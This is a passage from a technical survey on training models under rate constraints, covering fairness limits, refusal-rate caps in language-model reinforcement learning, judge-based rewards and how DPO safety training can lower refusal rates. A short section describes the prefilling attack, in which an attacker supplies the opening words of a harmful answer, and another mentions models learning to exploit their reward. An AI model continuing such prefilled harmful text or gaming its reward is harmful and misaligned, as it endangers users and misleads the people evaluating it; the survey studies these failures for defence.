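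If a company draws a new model from the mixture for each request, the refusal rate over many requests will be close to 5%. If it draws one model each morning, users will face an 8% rate on some days and 2% on others. But drawing for each request lets people resubmit a rejected application until they get the answer they want. Cotter and colleagues add that random classifiers need more memory, are harder to test and debug, and may feel less fair to the people they classify.

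A company with only a few models can remove the randomness by averaging their scores or combining their votes, but this may change the rates. It can also replace the random draw with a hash, a fixed calculation on the applicant's features that always sends the same application to the same model. This roughly preserves the rates if applicants' features vary enough. If many applicants have identical features, they all go to the same model, and a trivial edit to an application can still change the outcome. Cruz and colleagues cite work from 2019 on converting random classifiers into approximately equivalent deterministic ones.

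The simplest option is to keep one saved model. In experiments on seven datasets, Cotter and colleagues ranked the saved models by training loss and by worst violation, then chose the model whose worse rank of the two was best. On test data, this model never had both higher error and a larger violation than the shrunken mixture. Keeping the last model was riskier. On the COMPAS criminal-records data, error and violations oscillated during training, and on Bank Marketing, the last model trained with a surrogate in both updates made the same prediction for everyone.

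### Surrogate in both updates or in one

The original Adult experiment used linear models and applied the 95% requirement to four groups.

| Training | Models in mixture | Test error | Women's ratio | Black people's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Hinge in both updates | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Hinge for the model only | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

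Using true rates for the weights brought the ratios almost to 95% with no increase in error. This version met the requirement exactly on the training data and missed it slightly on the test data. The version that used the hinge in both updates exceeded the requirement, which reduced accuracy but left a margin for sampling error.

The larger comparison is less clear-cut. It includes four tasks from Google: deciding whether two listings describe the same business (Business Entity), which search results to show (Thresholding), whether a query calls for a map (Map Intent) and which results to discard (Filtering). The table compares shrunken mixtures and gives each one's largest constraint violation in percentage points. A negative number means the model met every limit with a margin.

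| Dataset | No constraint: error | Violation | Hinge in both: error | Violation | Hinge for the model only: error | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 9.37% | 1.52 | 9.49% | −0.30 | 9.51% | 0.19 |
| Adult | 14.28% | 5.55 | 14.42% | 0.25 | 14.32% | 5.59 |
| COMPAS | 31.09% | 10.82 | 36.76% | 2.84 | 31.74% | 1.11 |
| Business Entity | 15.20% | 23.57 | 25.35% | 2.82 | 19.83% | 8.98 |
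| Thresholding | 35.38% | 3.16 | 35.82% | 0 | 35.57% | −0.25 |
| Map Intent | 31.04% | 3.19 | 31.24% | 3.13 | 29.97% | 1.76 |
| Filtering | 27.61% | 32.27 | 33.69% | −0.12 | 32.39% | 1.30 |

Updating the constraint weights with true rates instead of the hinge gave lower error and a smaller violation on COMPAS, Thresholding and Map Intent, although the Thresholding violation was measured on training examples. On Adult, Business Entity and Filtering it gave lower error but a larger violation, and on Bank Marketing it was slightly worse on both. The paper calls the question inconclusive in one passage, but concludes that true rates generally help and advises against relaxing the constraint for both players.

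The training results favour the true rates more clearly than the test results do, with lower error and no larger violation on five of the seven datasets. Much of the disagreement on test data therefore comes from how well the results generalise. On Adult, the violation rose from 1.76 points in training to 5.59 in testing, and one constraint depended on only 345 Black people with positive labels in the training set. An over-strict surrogate can act as a safety margin of a size that nobody chose.

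The elaborate weight update seems to matter less. Cotter and colleagues also tried an ordinary multiplier updated with the true rates, which has no guarantee. It usually gave slightly smaller test violations and slightly higher error, though on Map Intent both were higher. They recommend it as the easier alternative, together with choosing the best saved model. On COMPAS, that combination met the limit on test data with an error of 31.01%, slightly below the unconstrained model's.

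FairGBM, a tool from Cruz and colleagues, applies the easier version to gradient boosting, which builds a classifier by adding one small decision tree at a time. Each new tree fits the negative gradient of the loss plus the weighted log-sigmoid proxies. Each multiplier then changes by its step size times the true gap between groups. With boosting, a random mixture also takes little storage, because the model after round t is the first t trees. To draw from the mixture, FairGBM picks t at random and uses only the first t trees.

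Cruz and colleagues tested FairGBM on five public datasets and on a real task, detecting fraud in account openings. They report that it predicts better than competing methods at the same level of fairness and trains about ten times faster. They also say the mixture has known bounds on its loss and violations. That claim looks too strong, because they use the ordinary multiplier update, for which Cotter and colleagues offer no proof. The log-sigmoid difference is also not an upper bound on the true gap. Cruz and colleagues note that the deterministic model, which uses the full set of trees, often performs about as well as the mixture.

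### Meeting the limit on new data

Counting the model's actual decisions removes the surrogate gap from the multiplier's update, but the model can still overfit the sample used for the count. Cotter and colleagues propose splitting the data so that the model player trains on one half of the examples and the weight player measures violations on the other half.

The reasoning resembles that for choosing a model's settings on a validation set. The held-out half influences the model only through m + 1 weights, however many parameters the model has. In the version with the simplest proof, the algorithm rounds the weights to a finite grid, and each grid point leads to one model that depends only on the training half. The held-out half then only selects from a finite list. With probability 1 − δ, every violation measured on n held-out examples is within

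R · √[(m·ln(10K/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2n)]

of its population value. Here R is the range of the constraint terms, K bounds the size of the loss and the proxies, and ε is the optimisation tolerance. With four constraints, R = 1, K = 10, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 held-out examples, the bound is about 4.6 percentage points. That is too loose to certify a 5% limit, but it would be the same for a model of any size.

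They compared this method with giving both players all the data, averaging over 100 runs.

| Dataset | Shared data: test error | Violation | Separate data: test error | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 17.3% | 2.2 | 19.9% | −0.8 |
| Business Entity | 22.2% | 7.3 | 22.1% | 7.2 |
| Adult | 15.6% | 1.1 | 16.9% | 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 35.3% | 3.8 | 37.8% | 0.4 |

On three of the four datasets, violations fell but error rose by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Part of that increase presumably comes from training the model on half as many examples. The neural networks used on Adult and COMPAS were deliberately oversized, so the method may help less with models that overfit less.

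Separate data does not let an engineer choose the probability of meeting the limit. Xue and colleagues designed their calibrated constraints to do that. A margin based on the standard error, which they also considered, generally makes the constraint non-convex and awkward for stochastic gradient methods. They instead require that the limit hold for every reweighting of the sample within a certain statistical distance of equal weights. In large samples this has nearly the same effect as adding z standard errors, where z = 1.645 for a 95% chance of success. For a 5% cap measured on 1,000 harmless requests, it amounts to aiming for about 4%, because

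0.040 + 1.645 · √(0.040 · 0.960/1,000) ≈ 0.050

The theory assumes a smooth constraint, a unique best solution and a limit that binds. Since rates are not smooth, Xue and colleagues also take gradients from a surrogate and update the multiplier with the original constraint. They trained logistic regression classifiers on the Adult dataset 100 times for each of several limits on the demographic parity difference, from 0.01 to 0.05. Ordinary constrained training met the limit at test time about half the time. The calibrated versions met it about as often as intended, and raising the chance of meeting it to 95% increased error by about two percentage points.

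The chance applies to each constraint separately. If ten constraints each have an independent 95% chance of holding, all ten hold only about 60% of the time. For all ten to have a 95% chance of holding together, each would need a chance of about 99.5%. Neither method protects against new data from a different population.

### When one model is nearly enough

Mixtures are necessary in general, but a sufficiently flexible model may barely need them. If no single input accounts for a noticeable share of the population, an unrestricted function can match a mixture's average rates without randomness by using one rule for some inputs and another for the rest.

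Chamon and colleagues build a theory of constrained learning on a related fact. They study the dual problem, which is to find

max over λ ≥ 0 of min over θ of [average loss + Σᵢ λᵢ · (average constraint loss i − limit i)]

on a sample, and they bound the difference between its value and the lowest loss achievable under the true constraints. The argument has three parts. With no restriction on the form of the function, and under mild conditions, the difference is zero even for non-convex losses. Using a neural network or another parametric model adds an error that depends on how well it can approximate such functions. Using a sample adds another error, which shrinks as the sample grows. The total also depends on how hard the constraints are to satisfy, and the losses must be bounded.

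Their standard for success is looser for the loss than for the constraints, which the first section covered. The loss may stay a fixed amount ε₀ away from the best possible value, however much data there is. They show that alternating between minimising over θ and raising λ yields nearly optimal and nearly feasible solutions.

They also give an example in which enforcing the constraints exactly on the sample fails almost surely. The better of two candidate models has a loss of 1/16 and meets both constraints in the population with no slack. A random quantity with mean zero shifts the two sample constraints in opposite directions, so whenever its sample average isn't zero, the better model violates one of them. Training then picks the other model, whose loss is 1/8. More data never fixes this, but loosening the limits slightly would.

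This theory addresses non-convexity but not the flatness of indicators. Replacing the indicators with surrogates throughout gives near-optimality only for the surrogate problem, which brings back the gap between the surrogate and original constraints.

### Constraints or fixed penalties

The alternative to these methods is to add each violation to the loss with a fixed weight. Cotter and colleagues object that the effect of a penalty weight depends on all the other weights, while requiring 80% recall in India means the same thing however many other requirements there are. Chamon and colleagues describe the search for good penalties as slow trial and error that may not produce a feasible model. Ramirez and colleagues made much the same argument for deep learning in 2025, and their cosine problem is a case where no fixed weight works.

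Penalties also have advantages. Training with a fixed penalty weight has no multiplier to update, produces one deterministic model, and still returns something usable when the constraints are impossible to meet. In constrained training, the multiplier on an impossible constraint grows without limit. Constrained training also needs tuning. Cotter and colleagues had to choose separate learning rates for the model and the multipliers, and they found no perfect rule for weighing error against violations when picking a model. A badly worded constraint can also encourage the wrong behavior. For example, if each group's false-positive rate may be up to 125% of the overall rate, training can loosen the limit by raising the overall rate.

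A search over penalty weights can also use true rates, as Bendekgey and Sudderth's did. In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues searched a grid of weights and found that the best single model generally did as well on test data as their random mixtures. However, the number of runs grows quickly with the number of weights. With ten values per weight, it rises from ten runs for one weight to 10,000 for four.

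For a single limit on a model that takes little compute to train, either approach is reasonable if someone counts the model's actual decisions before choosing the penalty weight. With several limits or training runs that take a lot of compute, adaptive multipliers updated using the true rates look like the better default. But there is little evidence for large neural networks. The comparisons of surrogates above used linear models, small networks and small ensembles, and the 2025 case against penalties is a position paper that relies more on argument and illustrative examples than on a broad comparison of tuned penalties and tuned constraints.

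## Language models sample their answers, so do they need a relaxation at all?

If a language model samples its answers, engineers can in principle train it on its true refusal rate without a relaxation. Unlike a classifier's thresholded decision, a sampled answer is random, and the probability of a refusal changes smoothly with the model's parameters. In practice, engineers still use substitutes in other parts of training, mostly because something has to judge the answers and because the worst answers are rare.

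### The gradient of a sampled refusal rate

Take one harmless request, and let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y. The probability of a refusal is

ρ = Σ_y π(y) · 1[y is a refusal]

The indicator depends on the text of y and not on the parameters, so only π(y) needs differentiating. Since ∇ln π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), we can replace ∇π(y) with π(y)·∇ln π(y):

∇ρ = Σ_y π(y) · 1[y is a refusal] · ∇ln π(y)

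The right side is an average over the model's own answers. To estimate it, an engineer samples answers, labels each one 0 or 1, multiplies each label by ∇ln π(y) and takes the mean. The term ln π(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the words in the answer, which training software can differentiate easily. This estimator is called the score-function gradient, or REINFORCE after a 1992 paper by Williams. The function that scores the samples need not be differentiable or even continuous, as *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) points out.

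Suppose a single parameter z controls refusals, and the model refuses with probability p = σ(z) = 0.2. The derivative of ln p with respect to z is 1 − p = 0.8, so each refusal contributes 0.8 to the estimate and every other answer contributes 0. The average is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which equals the slope p(1 − p) of the refusal rate.

The estimate is right on average but noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a constant b, called a baseline, from every label. This doesn't change the average, because the probabilities π(y) always sum to 1 and so ∇ln π(y) averages to zero. With b = 0.2, a refusal contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and any other answer contributes (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04. The average is still 0.16, but the standard deviation falls from 0.32 to 0.24.

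Training enforces a cap on refusals through the reward. If r(y) measures how good an answer y is, training maximises the average of r(y) − λ·1[y is a refusal]. The multiplier λ rises when the measured refusal rate is above the cap and falls when it is below. The updates to the model and to λ both use actual refusals, so the model's update can do without the proxy that Cotter and colleagues needed.

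### Rare events in small groups

The noise is much worse for rare events. When p = 0.01, the standard deviation of a single sample's contribution is about ten times the slope it estimates, and a baseline hardly reduces it. Estimating the slope to within 10% (one standard error) takes nearly 10,000 answers.

Training runs use far fewer answers per prompt. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model gives G answers to each prompt, often eight. The method then replaces each reward Rᵢ with an advantage,

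Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

and uses it to weight the gradient of that answer's log-probability. If all the rewards in a group are equal, GRPO sets the advantages to zero and the group teaches the model nothing. With an event that happens 1% of the time and eight samples, the probability that a group contains no such event is 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92. About 92% of groups therefore give no signal. A group would need 69 answers to have an even chance of containing one.

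*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, the strength of the signal from a group of G answers is √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of rewarded answers. The signal is strongest when half the answers are rewarded.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective. In the one-parameter example, the expected update in a very large group is √(p(1 − p)), whereas the slope of the rate is p(1 − p). Per percentage point of refusals, a prompt that the model refuses 1% of the time therefore gets about five times as much weight as one it refuses half the time. With groups of eight, the ratio is only about 1.4, because many groups for the rarely refused prompt contain no refusals and so produce no update. GRPO therefore follows the gradient of a transformed rate, while a cap usually applies to the plain average. Leaving out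 the division restores the gradient of the plain average, up to a constant factor.

A common response to silent groups is to discard them and sample more. *EP-GRPO* (2026) credits this technique, called dynamic sampling, to the DAPO method. For a 1% event, finding one informative group takes about 13 groups, or 104 answers, on average. Among the groups that are kept, the event occurs in about 13% of answers instead of 1%, so in constrained training the multiplier has to use the unfiltered count. If it were updated from the kept groups alone, it would keep rising even though the model was well under a 5% cap.

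A sparse signal does little harm if the limit is 5% and the event happens 1% of the time, because the model already meets the limit. It becomes a problem when the limit is much lower. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) observes that for an event much rarer than 1 in n, the average of n samples is almost always 0, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

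*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling for such measurements and matches brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method samples from an altered model q that produces harmful answers more often, then weights each harmful answer y by π(y)/q(y), where π is the original model, to correct for the alteration. If harmful answers have probability 0.0001 under π and 0.1 under q, about 50 of 500 samples will be harmful, with an average weight of 0.001, giving an estimate of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. In principle, the same weights would also give an unbiased score-function gradient, but Angell and colleagues developed the method for evaluation, and a poorly chosen q can make the weights very noisy.

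### Greedy decoding

The score-function gradient applies to the model's refusal rate when it samples. Many evaluations and some products instead use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, and the surrogate gap then returns in full.

Suppose the first word decides whether the model refuses, and that it refuses each of 1,000 harmless requests with probability 40%. Sampling gives a refusal rate of 40%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, gives a rate of 0, but the rate would jump to 100% if the probability of refusal were 60%. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. With two options, the refusal probability at temperature T is σ(z/T), where z is the log-odds of refusal at temperature 1. This is a sigmoid with steepness 1/T, and its limit as T falls to zero is greedy decoding. An event with a 1% chance at temperature 1 has a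 9% chance at temperature 2 and a 0.01% chance at temperature 0.5.

Real models show differences of this kind, though less extreme ones on average:

- Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B with five random seeds. The label (refusal, partial answer or compliance) changed between seeds for 5.1% of prompts under greedy decoding and 23.6% at temperature 1. The greedy figure isn't zero because of hardware rounding and noise in the judge.
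- Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven models at temperature 2, which is unusually high. When a model refused a prompt under greedy decoding, it also refused in 91.9% of sampled answers on average.
- Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. It answered 1.6% of them harmfully under greedy decoding, but 74.0% produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples at temperature 1.

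A request with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer would produce at least one in 63% of such tests, so the last figure may be less alarming than it sounds. Whether such a small chance matters depends on how many people use the model.

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) studies controllers for continuous tasks that train with random noise and run without it. Removing the noise changes each average cost by at most L·s·√d, where s is the size of the noise, d is the number of dimensions it affects and L measures how fast the cost can change. With L = 1, s = 0.1 and d = 4, the cost changes by at most 0.2. But the bound does not apply to the refusal rate under greedy decoding, because that rate jumps and so has no finite L.

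An engineer who plans to deploy with greedy decoding could adapt the proxy-Lagrangian method by using sampled answers to compute the gradient and refusals counted under greedy decoding to update the multiplier. The multiplier should then reflect the deployed refusal rate, although the sampled and greedy rates can still move differently.

### A judge's probability in place of its verdict

Training runs score tens of thousands of answers, so an automatic judge, usually another model, also has to decide whether each answer is a refusal or is harmful. The score-function gradient is then exact for the rate at which the judge gives positive verdicts, but better gradients can't reduce the measurement error caused by the judge's mistakes.

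Many judges return a probability, and engineers often relax the verdict by using that probability directly as the reward. If a judge gives every answer a 30% chance of being harmful, the average probability is 0.30, but the share of harmful verdicts is 0 with any cutoff above 30%. It isn't obvious which figure is the substitute for the other, however. If the judge's probabilities were right on average, 0.30 would be the true rate of harm, although a judge's average can be biased too.

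The probability is attractive because it rarely ties. Eight answers with the same verdict can have eight different probabilities, so the group still gives a training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical training guide, recommends graded rewards for that reason, but warns that they are safe only when the score is close to the real goal. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) trains with continuous scores for safety, usefulness and honesty. On harmless prompts, its reward takes a minimum so that a very safe but useless answer cannot score well.

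If all eight answers are harmless, though, the probabilities can only rank harmless answers, so the signal doesn't separate safe answers from harmful ones. GRPO still magnifies any differences in their rewards. Suppose seven answers have a reward of 0.98 and one has 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the 0.99 answer an advantage of √7 ≈ 2.65, the same as a single safe answer among seven harmful ones would get under a 0-or-1 reward.

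### Probability and verdict compared in safety training

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, computing the reward from Jev, a commercial judge that returns only the probability of a label. On harmful prompts, one version of the reward was 1 minus the probability of harm. The other was 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Both versions rewarded the model for not refusing other prompts. Each run had 300 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 prompts per step, and each condition had two random seeds.

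They also tracked missed harm, which occurs when a reference judge rates an answer to a harmful prompt as harmful but Jev gives it at most a 7% chance of being harmful. The reward did not use the reference judges. The table shows results for both seeds, with arrows from the value in the first 50 steps to the value in the second half of training.

| Measure | Original model | Probability | Verdict | Probability, plus helpfulness reward |
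|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers on HarmBench | 28.7% | 4.0%, 15.3% | 16.3%, 16.7% | 1.7%, 3.3% |
| Harmful-prompt groups with no signal | n/a | 75%, 70% | 92%, 92% | 75%, 67% |
| Missed harm, by Qwen3Guard | n/a | 1.48→0.54%, 1.74→1.30% | 2.41→3.93%, 2.00→3.74% | 1.25→0.47%, 1.43→0.47% |
| Missed harm, by gpt-oss-120b | n/a | 0.70→0.44%, 1.12→0.72% | 1.42→1.98%, 1.49→2.16% | 0.45→0.41%, 0.84→0.45% |
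| Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | 28.7% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 42.8%, 22.9% |
| Win rate against original model | 50% | 22.7%, 34.1% | 27.5%, 33.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |

The study used 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. OR-Bench-Hard is a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The win rate is measured on ordinary instructions, with another model as the judge.

The verdict reward reduced harmful answers on HarmBench, but by Qwen3Guard's labels, the harm that Jev missed rose significantly in both seeds. A developer who looked only at HarmBench would have accepted the verdict reward. A plausible reason for the rise is that a verdict gives full reward to every answer below 50%, so an answer with a 1% chance of harm earns the same reward as one with a 40% chance, whereas a reward based on the probability is higher for the 1% answer.

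Lee and colleagues also suggest that verdicts produce too large a signal in the remaining groups, because early in training the rewards in those groups had a standard deviation of about 0.41, compared with 0.06 for the probability. That explanation seems doubtful, since their runs divided each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which puts both kinds of group on the same scale.

The case for the probability is weaker than the table's first row suggests. Its advantage on HarmBench comes almost entirely from one seed, since 15.3% and 16.7% are within sampling error of each other on 300 requests. Results also changed a lot within runs, with the probability version's second seed going from 1.3% at step 200 to 15.3% at step 300. The HarmBench evaluation used greedy decoding, while training sampled at temperature 1, so the benchmark didn't measure the rate that training was reducing.

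Other conditions in the same study gave mixed results, so a graded reward does not guarantee less missed harm. When gpt-4o-mini replaced Jev and supplied 0-or-1 verdicts, harmful answers from Llama fell to 6.0% and 7.7%, even though 87% to 88% of groups gave no signal. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 24.0% to only 17.0% and 19.7% with those verdicts, but to 5.3% and 4.7% with Jev's probability. With probabilities from WildGuard, an openly available judge, missed harm on Llama rose significantly in one seed as measured by gpt-oss-120b, but stayed flat as measured by Qwen3Guard.

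The measure of missed harm is unreliable. Two people labelled 200 answers from the end of two further probability runs. Among answers that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, the final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3%. The annotators' agreement was low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they never both called an answer in this group harmful. Nobody labelled answers from the verdict runs, so only automatic judges measured the rise there. The rise was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, and gpt-oss-120b's judgments showed no significant change on those prompts.

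Both rewards made the model much less helpful. Adding a helpfulness score on the other prompts solved this on Llama, though in one seed refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose to 42.8%. On Qwen, the model still lost to the original more often than it won. All the runs used fixed rewards and none capped refusals or harm, so they don't show how either form would behave with a multiplier. Nobody has repeated the comparison on models larger than 8 billion parameters.

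### When discrete rewards work better

Outside safety training, some experiments favour discrete rewards. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that continuous scores are oversensitive, meaning they differ between equally good answers. For example, a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019 has several correct answers, but one popular reward model gave them scores from −1.3 to −19.3. Training on such scores can teach a model to favour answers that score higher but are no better, and GRPO makes this easier because it divides by the standard deviation.

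Their remedy runs the reward model several times with small random changes to estimate how uncertain each score is. It then groups answers whose scores are probably equivalent and gives each group a whole-number reward based on its rank. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt and four reward models. The grouped rewards did clearly better in 10 of 24 comparisons on mathematics and instruction-following, and clearly worse in none. *Echo-N1* (2025) likewise found that discrete rewards beat continuous ones in training for empathetic conversation, and that the model began exploiting its reward later.

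These results conflict less with Lee and colleagues' than they appear to. Grouping ties only answers that the reward model can't reliably tell apart, and it can keep several levels, whereas a single threshold ties answers that differ greatly. When Viswanathan and colleagues split one reward model's scores at the median, the share of good–bad pairs that it ranked correctly fell from 99.2% to 67.6%. Grouping kept that share at 97.4%.

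*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) combines binary and continuous rewards for mathematics. A checker gives each answer a verdict of 0 or 1, and a reward model's continuous score then ranks answers only within the range that the verdict allows. This combination did better than either signal alone. The equivalent for safety training would be a reward with a few levels, or a binary verdict refined by a bounded score. Lee and colleagues tested only binary and continuous rewards, and they name rewards with three or five levels as an untested option.

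## Does training a model to prefer refusals raise its refusal rate?

Training a model to prefer refusals can raise its refusal rate when the training pairs compare refusals with harmful answers, but can lower it when most pairs compare two refusals. These methods train on fixed answers collected beforehand, which takes much less computation than sampling and judging new answers throughout training, but the refusal rate no longer appears in the objective.

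### Two losses for fixed answers

The simpler loss is −ln π(y⁺), the negative log-likelihood of a reference refusal y⁺ to a harmful request. As before, π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y. Training to minimise this loss is called supervised fine-tuning.

This loss does bound the quantity of interest. The probability ρ that the model refuses in any wording is at least π(y⁺), so

1 − ρ ≤ 1 − π(y⁺) ≤ −ln π(y⁺)

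A loss of 0.05 therefore means that the model refuses that request at least 95% of the time when it samples at temperature 1, but losses are rarely that low. If a refusal has 40 words and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the loss is 8.9 and the bound is useless, even if the model always refuses with different wording. The bound also covers only the training requests. In a fine-tuning study described in the next section, training on safe answers raised measured harm for two of three models.

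Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses pairs of answers to the same request, a preferred answer y⁺ and a dispreferred answer y⁻. Its derivation starts from a different goal, which is to maximise the average reward r(y) minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model π₀. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved, and π₀ is usually the model as it was before preference training. The solution is

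π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β·ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β·ln Z. DPO then assumes that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), which is known as the Bradley–Terry model. The subtraction cancels Z, so fitting the recorded preferences means minimising

−ln σ(β · [ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Engineers can compute this loss without a reward model, but it depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it stays the same if both fall by 5. The linear fairness surrogate ignores the intercept for a similar reason. Because probabilities must add up to 1, pairs that covered every possible answer would fix the level of each probability, but a dataset usually has only two answers per request.

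### How probability can move to a harmful answer

Suppose a model can answer a harmful request in three ways: with refusal A, refusal B or a harmful answer C. The training pair prefers A to B because A is more polite. Changing one parameter of a neural network usually affects many answers at once, so let a parameter s leave A's score unchanged, lower B's score by s and raise C's score by 2s. The probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. With β = 0.1, the results are:

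| s | Refusal A | Refusal B | Harmful answer C | Refusal rate | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 85% | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 66% | 0.668 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 41% | 0.644 |

The loss falls whenever s rises, so gradient descent keeps raising s. A becomes more likely relative to B, which satisfies the preference pair, but both lose probability to C. Training on the likelihood of A would instead lower s to about −0.23 and raise the refusal rate to 90%.

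In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" to mean a fall in the preferred answers' average log-probability during successful training. It is often harmless, because the probability may move to equally good answers. To find out when it is harmful, they trained three small models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and forms of "Yes" became more likely. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the meaning of the answer stayed the same because variants such as "yes" became more likely.

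In their explanation, a language model scores each possible next word z by taking the inner product of that word's vector, W_z, with a vector that summarises the text so far. Training on a pair of one-word responses pushes the summary vector in the direction W₊ − W₋, where W₊ and W₋ are the vectors of the preferred and dispreferred words. Any other word then gains or loses log-probability according to its inner product with W₊ − W₋, apart from a term that all these other words share. If the preferred and dispreferred words have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what their vectors have in common, and the remaining direction may favour a word with the opposite meaning.

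### Models that refused less after learning to prefer refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether the same thing happens in safety training. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, and had each write two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a general reward model to pick the preferred answer when both had the same label. They then trained each model with DPO on 85% of its pairs and kept the rest for testing.

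On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain these drops, because nothing in the training data rewarded the models for helping with harmless requests.

But for over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the pair taught the model only which refusal was better. With a 0-or-1 reward for refusing, these pairs would have provided no training signal, just as a group of equal rewards provides none in GRPO. The tie-break turned them into training pairs, and DPO widened the difference between two similar refusals in whatever way lowered its loss. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results.

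To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from their theory, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). A hidden embedding is the vector that the network computes from the text before each word. If H⁺ is the sum of these vectors over the preferred answer and H⁻ the sum over the dispreferred one, then

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

With H⁺ = (3, 1), a similar dispreferred answer with H⁻ = (3, 2) scores 11 − 10 = 1, and a very different one with H⁻ = (−1, 3) scores 0 − 10 = −10. The derivation treats the embeddings as freely adjustable and sets some coefficients to 1 even though they vary, so the score needed an empirical check. On subsets of 512 pairs from an ordinary preference dataset, a higher score always came with a larger fall in the preferred answers' log-probability. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the answers and the similarity of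 their final embeddings, did not predict the fall.

For the safety data, they adjusted the score for answer length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a likelihood term to the loss on the full data also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusals more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more than that brought the drop back. A smaller dataset means less training, which might explain why the drop disappeared but not why refusals increased.

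Pairs with two refusals, or two non-refusals, tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two non-refusals, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on all the pairs. The problem therefore seems to come more from how similar the two answers are than from anything specific to refusals. DPO on pairs of human-labelled answers from a varied set of models caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals.

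### Wrong rankings and shallow refusals

DPO can also fail at the narrower task of making the preferred answer more likely than the dispreferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback often ranked pairs incorrectly, even on their training data. The paper attributes this largely to the reference model.

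The reference model can cause a wrong ranking. Suppose it gives y⁻ 100 times the probability of y⁺. With β = 0.1, training can lower the loss from 0.693 to 0.5 and still leave y⁻ about 1.3 times as likely as y⁺. Likelihood displacement is a separate problem that can occur even when the ranking is correct. In the three-answer example, the model ranks A above B throughout, but its refusal rate falls by more than half.

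In 2024, Qi and colleagues found another weakness in safety training, which had mainly changed the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens (words or pieces of words). A model trained this way may nearly always open with an apology, but if an attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer (a prefilling attack), the model may continue it. A refusal rate measured on ordinary prompts does not reveal this weakness, because the model starts each answer itself.

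Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, address both the shallow refusals and DPO's dependence on differences. They point out that DPO's updates shrink as the gap between the two answers' scores widens. At β = 0.5, the value they used, the weight on the update is 0.5 when training starts and about 0.007 once the gap has grown by 10. By then DPO has nearly stopped raising the refusal's score, even if the refusal is still very unlikely.

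Their loss separates the two goals:

−ln π(refusal | request + first k words of a harmful answer) + (2/β) · ln(1 + [π(harmful)/π₀(harmful)]^β)

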